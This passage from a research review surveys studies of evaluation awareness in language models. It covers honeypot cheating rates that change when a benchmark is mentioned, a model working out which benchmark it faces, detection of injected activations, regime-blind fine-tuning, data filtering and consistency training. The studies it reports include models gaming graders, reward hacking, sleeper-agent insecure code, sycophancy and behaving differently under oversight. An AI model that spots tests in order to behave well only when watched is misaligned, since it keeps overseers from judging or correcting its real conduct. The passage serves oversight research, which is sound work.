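A much smaller experiment seems to conflict with the OpenAI study. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice ran a honeypot (a task set up to tempt a model to cheat) with and without one extra line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

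| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The change in Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from a couple of days' work in one environment, and the researcher calls it very tentative. The researcher also chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing of several in earlier work. The result may not generalise to other prompts or environments.

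The conflict with Hsu and Arnesen may be smaller than it looks, because the model is told in the added line both that there is a benchmark and that it measures behaviour. The second detail is a strong hint about the objective for an agent inclined to cheat. A version that mentioned only "a benchmark" would help to separate the two effects. The models may also differ, since the same line hardly affected Fable 5.1.

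Fable 5.2 still cheated on the comparison task, an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws. The researcher concluded that it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did and had improved mainly on recognisable honeypots. If so, a low cheating rate on honeypots is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what the test rewards. Apollo Research describes how a model might correctly identify an alignment test, in which it ought to refuse dangerous instructions, but conclude that the grader rewards obedience. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as representing a grader and adapting behaviour to what the model believes the grader rewards. Under this definition, noticing the grader would make a reward-seeking model do worse if it was mistaken about what the grader rewards. This could explain the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found, though the association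 they report between wrong objectives and larger gaps does not prove it.

### Inferring a benchmark from the form of a question

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) gives the clearest account of a model working out that it was being tested. It describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, although nobody had asked it to look for a test.

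In one case, after hundreds of failed attempts to answer a question, Opus 4.6 judged that the question looked artificial and suspected that it came from a benchmark. It then considered the benchmarks it knew one by one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions. It eventually identified the benchmark as BrowseComp.

The model went from an odd feature of the data to a general hypothesis, then to a specific one it could check. Benchmark authors deliberately write questions built from several obscure clues, which users seldom need answered. The failed searches were further evidence, because an everyday question would more often have had an accessible answer. Neither sign was conclusive, because a quiz enthusiast might have sent the same question. The model could settle the matter only because benchmarks are public.

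The effect on the benchmark result was small. Anthropic later found 11 questions that a multi-agent version of Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways, which can include finding answers leaked onto the web as well as recognising the test. When Anthropic reran them with the leaks blocked, the model still answered eight correctly, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. An average score can therefore barely change even when recognition in a single episode is striking.

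### From whole episodes to their parts

Most of these results concern whether a model can tell which episodes are tests. They provide little evidence about when, within an episode, the model first has enough information to tell. EvalDetectBench presents each transcript whole, so it cannot measure the kind of detection delay discussed in the section on CUSUM. Two cases do show when suspicion appeared. In the BrowseComp case, it appeared after many failed searches. In the long emotional-support conversation, it appeared in activations well before it appeared in visible reasoning. But these are individual examples, and it is not known when an ideal analyst would have become suspicious in either. Cutting the same transcripts off at different points and asking for a judgement at each would measure this better.

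There is even less evidence about whether models can infer where operators intervene. The questions in EvalDetectBench cover a transcript's origin, purpose and style, but not which message revealed that it was a test. Heidari and colleagues' main probe reads the activations at the last token of a prompt, which can combine clues from anywhere in the prompt. The natural language autoencoder gives a description for a particular token, but that token is where the network represents a test, and the clue may have come much earlier.

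Anthropic's audits make the question harder because they combine several interventions. The investigating model can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results and insert turns attributed to the tested model. Anthropic acknowledges that flaws in its simulated computers can also reveal a test. A model that represents such an episode as an evaluation might be responding to any of these, and a single awareness score does not distinguish them.

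When peralice added one line and compared the results, the researcher knew which part of the input had changed, so the model did not have to find it. To test whether the model can find a change itself, a researcher would take a real session, replace one message or file with an invented one, and ask the model which item was invented. The test would also need untouched sessions and sessions with strange but genuine items.

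## What in the training data helps or hinders the inference

A researcher who ran that test could also train the model on it by showing it the correct answer each time. This would give the model the regime labels it usually lacks. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) did this for altered activations.

### Labelled examples of interventions

They fine-tuned seven open-weight models to say whether they detected an injected concept and to name it. Half of the detection examples contained a concept vector. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest contained either a random vector of the same size or no injection. The test used 121 concepts that were absent from training. Four of the models show the range:

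| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named correctly after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No model gave a false alarm on unaltered inputs after training.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain why such training should work. If ordinary activations vary like a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best detector for a vector $v$ injected at strength $\alpha$ is

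$$\mathrm{SNR} = \alpha \sqrt{v^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

An injection is therefore easier to detect if it is strong or points in a direction in which activations rarely vary. Gemma's results fit the claim about strength. It detected almost no injections below strength 1 and over 90% of them at strength 2.

Gemma's skill was mostly limited to vectors similar in direction to those it was trained on. The researchers computed vectors by other methods, scaled them to the same size, and compared their directions with those of the training vectors. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Gemma detected at least 64% of injections when the similarity was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% when it was below 0.3. The researchers conclude that it had learned to recognise a family of directions, not anomalies in general. This may be partly because the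 training data included random vectors that the model was supposed to reject.

Learning to detect injections did not help the models resist them. The researchers injected five of the models with vectors that pushed them towards a particular wrong answer to a factual question. All five gave that answer more often after detection training than before, and Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the reason is that strong injections had often made the original models write gibberish, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Even with no injection, the fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with from 1% to 23%.

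The training rewarded models for reporting an injection, not for answering correctly despite one. These results therefore show that learning to detect injections does not automatically make a model resist them, but a model might still learn both. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that preference training could produce detection without any labelled injections.

### Variety and frequency

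Labelled examples help most when they resemble the interventions the model will meet later. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained three Llama models to say which of ten sentences had an injection. They varied the type of vector and the layer where they added it. These are the average scores over many layers and strengths, where guessing would score 10%:

| Training | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
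|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Concept vectors, always at the same layer | 28.2% | 22.0% | 22.7% |
| Concept vectors, at random layers | 60.6% | 34.7% | 28.3% |
| Random noise, at random layers | 14.9% | 14.4% | 16.8% |

Varying the injection layer during training helped all three models, partly because the test covered many layers, so a model trained on one layer faced mostly unfamiliar injections. The two larger models could already score 100% at their best layer and strength, and training made them accurate over a wider range. The benefit for a related task was less clear. When the 1B model had to say which of two sentences had the stronger injection, one version of the training raised its score from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would score 50%.

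Frequency matters for a different reason, which is that it affects how much a regime label is worth. In the earlier example, "yes" was the correct answer in 90% of ordinary episodes and 30% of altered ones. The average saving in log loss from knowing the regime depends on how many episodes the operator alters:

| Share of episodes altered | Saving from the label |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.205 nats |
| 20% | 0.145 nats |
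| 1% | 0.010 nats |
| 0.1% | 0.001 nats |
| 0% or 100% | 0 |

Learning to recognise interventions helps a model little during training if they are rare, and not at all if they are constant, because the model then sees no unaltered data and learns the altered data as normal. But theory does not set a minimum frequency, since even a tiny average benefit can add up over a very large training set.

The fine-tuning experiments do not fill this gap. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used a fixed mixture of altered and unaltered examples. Hahami and colleagues included an injection in every training example, so their models were trained to locate an injection but not to detect whether there was one.

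### Cues that always accompany an intervention

If every altered episode in training contains a particular phrase and no ordinary episode does, the phrase alone is enough to identify the altered episodes. A model that has learned to use it can't lower its loss further by learning subtler signs. It will detect interventions that contain the phrase but miss any that don't. It will also raise false alarms when the phrase appears for some other reason, much as GPT-5.2's hidden metadata tags could reveal a replayed message regardless of who wrote it.

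*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a practical case of a model tying its behaviour to such a cue. Developers who have to train on harmful examples can use inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt that explains the harmful behaviour, such as a statement that the model writes insecure code. The model then tends to misbehave only when that prompt is present. Restoring the prompt after training, or using a close paraphrase, can bring the misbehaviour back.

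A cue can also affect behaviour without the model forming any general idea of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) notes that superficial formatting may change a model's answers even when its activations contain no reusable distinction between evaluation and deployment.

### Matching each variable or the whole combination

An operator can alter an input so that each part looks ordinary but the combination is unusual. In the matched replacement, for example, the replies look odd only next to the requests.

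The operator would have to match the joint distribution to remove that evidence too. In the running example, the operator would draw the new reply from $N(x_1, 1)$, as the model does. The operator could then swap one typical reply for another without leaving any evidence in the pair, but could not make the model continue from a reply it would almost never have written. Evaluators often use prefills to make a model continue from such a reply. An edit that creates a very rare situation will therefore usually leave some evidence, although a particular model may be unable to use it.

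*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model could recognise a whole test, by its task or by its simulated environment. To check which one models relied on, the researchers collected real coding sessions from the UK AI Security Institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They argue that if tests and deployment contain the same mix of tasks, any suspicion the tasks provoke will occur about equally often in both. However, a real task may still not fit its simulated environment. It would look odd, for example, in a set of files that lacked the history such a task normally has.

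### Regimes that reward different outputs

As the log-loss calculation showed, recognising a regime improves predictions only if the correct output depends on it. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) compared monitored and unmonitored versions of its scenarios and reports that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on whether someone is overseeing it. On an outside benchmark, the trained models mentioned being in a test in at most 1% of episodes, compared with 6–23% for the original model and a control.

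So a model's behaviour can depend strongly on oversight even though its reasoning hardly ever mentions tests. However, the reviewer in these scenarios was part of the story, and responding to such a reviewer is easier than inferring that an unseen operator has changed something.

### Documents about tests and training

A model can learn from descriptions of tests what tests look like, how common they are and why operators run them, which its own inputs may not show. This information affects both its estimate of what altered data look like and its ability to attribute an oddity in its inputs to an operator.

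Documents can also teach a response to tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used about 164,000 synthetic documents to teach a model to write a marker when it thought it was in an evaluation. The model was then trained on edited answers. In the answers to test prompts, the editing kept the marker but removed any reasoning about it and any mention of being tested. The marker can then indicate that the model suspects a test even when the model doesn't say so. Heidari and colleagues cite work by Deckenbach and colleagues in which fine-tuning on documents about evaluation design made models score as safer, though the models did not mention the tests.

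These experiments do not show how much models learn from the documents already in their pretraining data. Heidari and colleagues found that base models could already separate benchmark questions from user chats, but those models had read both ordinary conversations and discussions of benchmarks. Training otherwise identical models with and without the discussions would separate the two effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic stories in which an AI system behaves well or badly shapes a model's later behaviour, but this finding does not show whether documents help a model recognise tests.

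The table brings these properties together:

| Property of the training data | Statistical condition it affects | Effect on the inference | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled interventions | Whether the learner knows the regimes | Helps | Measured for altered activations |
| Varied interventions | Whether training covers later interventions | Helps with unfamiliar ones | Measured for layers and vector types |
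| Frequent interventions | How much a regime label is worth | Helps, unless nearly every episode is altered | Inferred |
| A cue that is always present | Whether the change is separable from the cue | Helps with the cue, hinders without it | Dependence on cues measured, neglect of other evidence inferred |
| Inputs matched one variable at a time | Whether single variables reveal the regime | Hinders only learners that ignore relationships | Inferred |
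| Inputs matched jointly | Distance between the full distributions | Makes it impossible if the match is exact | Proved in theory |
| Different outputs rewarded | Information the regime adds about the correct output | Helps | Incentive inferred, effect on behaviour measured |
| Documents about tests | Knowledge of altered data and of operators | Helps | Effect on behaviour measured, effect on localisation inferred |

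### Regime-blind fine-tuning

Developers can also train a model to discard information about the regime. Santos-Grueiro calls this regime-blind fine-tuning and motivates it with a bound. Let $Z$ be everything the model observes and $R$ the regime, either test or deployment. Suppose that each action has a loss between 0 and $B$. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the model's average losses in the two regimes, then

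$$\Delta \le B\sqrt{2\, I(Z; R)}$$

where $I(Z;R)$ is the information that the observations carry about the regime. The model's actions can't carry more information about the regime than its observations do, and if they carry little, the two regimes must produce similar actions. The same argument applies to an internal representation if everything that influences the action passes through it. For example, a cue that lets the model guess the regime correctly 55% of the time carries about 0.005 nats, so the gap can be at most about a tenth of $B$.

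The bound depends on two conditions missing from the theorem. First, the same action must have the same loss in both regimes. Otherwise, a model that acts identically in both could have a loss of 0 in tests and $B$ in deployment. Second, the regimes must be equally common. If tests make up a share $\pi$ of episodes, the $2I$ under the square root becomes $I/(2\pi(1-\pi))$, which is much larger when tests are rare.

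The training method sets the model against a probe:

1. The probe reads the output of the model's last layer at the final token and learns to predict the regime.
2. The model learns to do its task while making the probe's predictions worse. Its loss is $L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{probe}}$, where a larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on it to hide the regime.
3. The two steps repeat, so the probe keeps adapting to the model's changes.

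Santos-Grueiro tried this on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. In each of three cases, the model first learned to misbehave in only one regime:

| Case | Cue for the regime | Misbehaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Persona of a scientist or a flat-Earther | Agrees with a false claim | Stopped, but only at high pressure | Stopped, then returned at higher pressure |
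| Sleeper agent | Year in the prompt | Writes insecure code | Never stopped | Stopped, then returned |
| Data leakage | Debug mode on or off | Reveals a memorised secret | Stopped at high pressure | Stopped, returned, then stopped again |

Data leakage in Qwen is the only case that went as hoped, with the misbehaviour ending just as the probe's accuracy fell to chance. In Llama, sycophancy and data leakage both stopped at pressures where the probe could still read the regime, so behaviour can change while the regime stays readable. The sleeper agent in Llama may be another example, but the paper describes the probe's accuracy as above chance in the text and near chance in a figure caption.

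Qwen's sycophancy shows the opposite pattern. The probe's accuracy fell to chance at moderate pressure, but the model still agreed with the flat-Earther and gave the scientist the true answer. Its answers still depended on the persona, so information about the persona must still have influenced them, even though the probe, a small network, could no longer detect it. Santos-Grueiro therefore describes the method as making regime-dependent behaviour harder to learn rather than erasing the information.

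Information about the regime can also bypass the probe. The last layer's output at one token determines only the next token, but later tokens can use states that the model stored in earlier layers. The regime can therefore still affect the rest of an answer even if it is hidden at one position.

The measurements are also coarse. In each sweep, Santos-Grueiro measured misbehaviour on one fixed prompt, so the rate could only be 0% or 100%, and some of the apparent reversals might disappear with more prompts. In all three cases, the prompt displayed the cue openly. The study therefore tests whether training can stop a model from using a visible cue, which is simpler than stopping it from combining many faint ones.

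### Filtering out descriptions of oversight

In November 2026, Cam proposed that developers of potentially dangerous models keep details of how they train, test and oversee them out of the pretraining data. With little information about how graders work, a model would gain less from reasoning about them, and tests might catch misbehaviour for longer. Mythos 5.1 already tended to reason about graders before its reinforcement learning, which gives the proposal some support, though the habit did not necessarily come from pretraining.

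Cam says that the argument is largely intuitive and conceptual, and that the research group Geodesic is running experiments. For now, the evidence for filtering comes from other subjects. Anthropic built classifiers to find hazardous weapons information in pretraining data. The best had an F1 score of 0.96 but took too much compute to run on everything, while one that needed less compute scored 0.94. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical content token by token. A 1.8-billion-parameter model then needed about 7,000 times as much compute to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text, and the effect grew with model size.

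Other results are less encouraging. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering protein models' training data removed the targeted abilities selectively, but that fine-tuning could sometimes restore them. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examined filtering at a later stage, when a model learns from example answers. Dropping certain prompts did not remove two unwanted behaviours, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario, but keeping the prompts and taking the answers from a different model did. The behaviours had apparently spread through features of the answers that a filter for obvious examples would miss.

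Filtering alignment research out of the training data also makes a model less useful for doing that research, as *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) acknowledged. The post proposes testing the filtered model first and teaching it the research only if it seems safe. But the model would learn the research after the tests, so good results would be weaker evidence about the version people use.

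According to the theory of change detection, a learner that knows the ordinary distribution well can detect a change quickly without a description of the new distribution. Filtering the training data may therefore be better at stopping a model from concluding "this is a test" than at stopping it from noticing that something is unusual. A model trained by reinforcement learning can also learn about graders from being graded.

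### Making tests match real use

Making tests more like real use leaves less evidence for telling the two apart. If they matched exactly, no model could distinguish them, however capable it was or whatever data it was trained on.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared GPT-5.2's behavior in real use, simulated deployment and traditional evaluations. It measured how often the model classified an episode as an evaluation, mentioned an alignment test, and engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about how its performance would be judged. All three rates in simulated deployment were within 2.6 times those in real use, much closer than the rates in traditional evaluations.

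A ratio alone doesn't show how much evidence remains. If a model suspected a test in 1% of real episodes and 2.6% of simulated ones, its suspicions would rarely distinguish the two. With rates of 30% and 78%, the ratio is the same, but its suspicions would often distinguish them. Equal rates would show only that this sign carried no information, and the model might have others.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a language model called Beam. Except on jailbreak tests, Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as in deployment. The report treats frequent mentions as a warning that an evaluation may be unrealistic, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

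The main objection is that the tests that most need to be realistic are the hardest to make realistic. Evaluators can replay ordinary requests, but chances to sabotage a project or escape supervision seldom occur in real use, so evaluators have few examples to copy. Even a realistic invented scenario would still be an unusual combination of events.

### Training for the same behaviour either way

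Anthropic's constitution describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, which includes behaving the same whether or not they think someone is testing them. This approach is attractive because it doesn't depend on hiding the tests. If the same output is right whether or not the model is being tested, training doesn't reward it for detecting tests, and a model that detects them anyway should act no differently.

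*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training models to respond the same way with and without irrelevant cues. Gautam and colleagues applied consistency training to models that misbehaved when their inoculation prompt was restored. They collected each model's answers without the prompt, then trained it to give the same answers with the prompt. Misbehaviour with the prompt fell to nearly zero on average across three models, and paraphrases of the prompt lost much of their effect. The same method stopped harmful prefills from increasing compliance in two models, without requiring the models to recognise the inserted text.

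The choice of training target matters. Methods that matched activations instead of outputs did not work against prefills, and they made Gemma more prone to express frustration after repeated rejection. Consistency training can also make a model consistently bad, because the model's own answers are a poor target if they are already wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods on 108 models trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but increased sycophancy.

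It is uncertain how far consistency extends beyond the cues used in training. Both versions of every paired example come from training, so a model could learn to treat them alike and still respond to some other sign of deployment. Fable 5.2 cheated less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, which suggests that Anthropic has not fully achieved its aim. peralice calls the result tentative and describes Fable 5.2 as apparently the first model whose cheating depends on whether it is told about a test.
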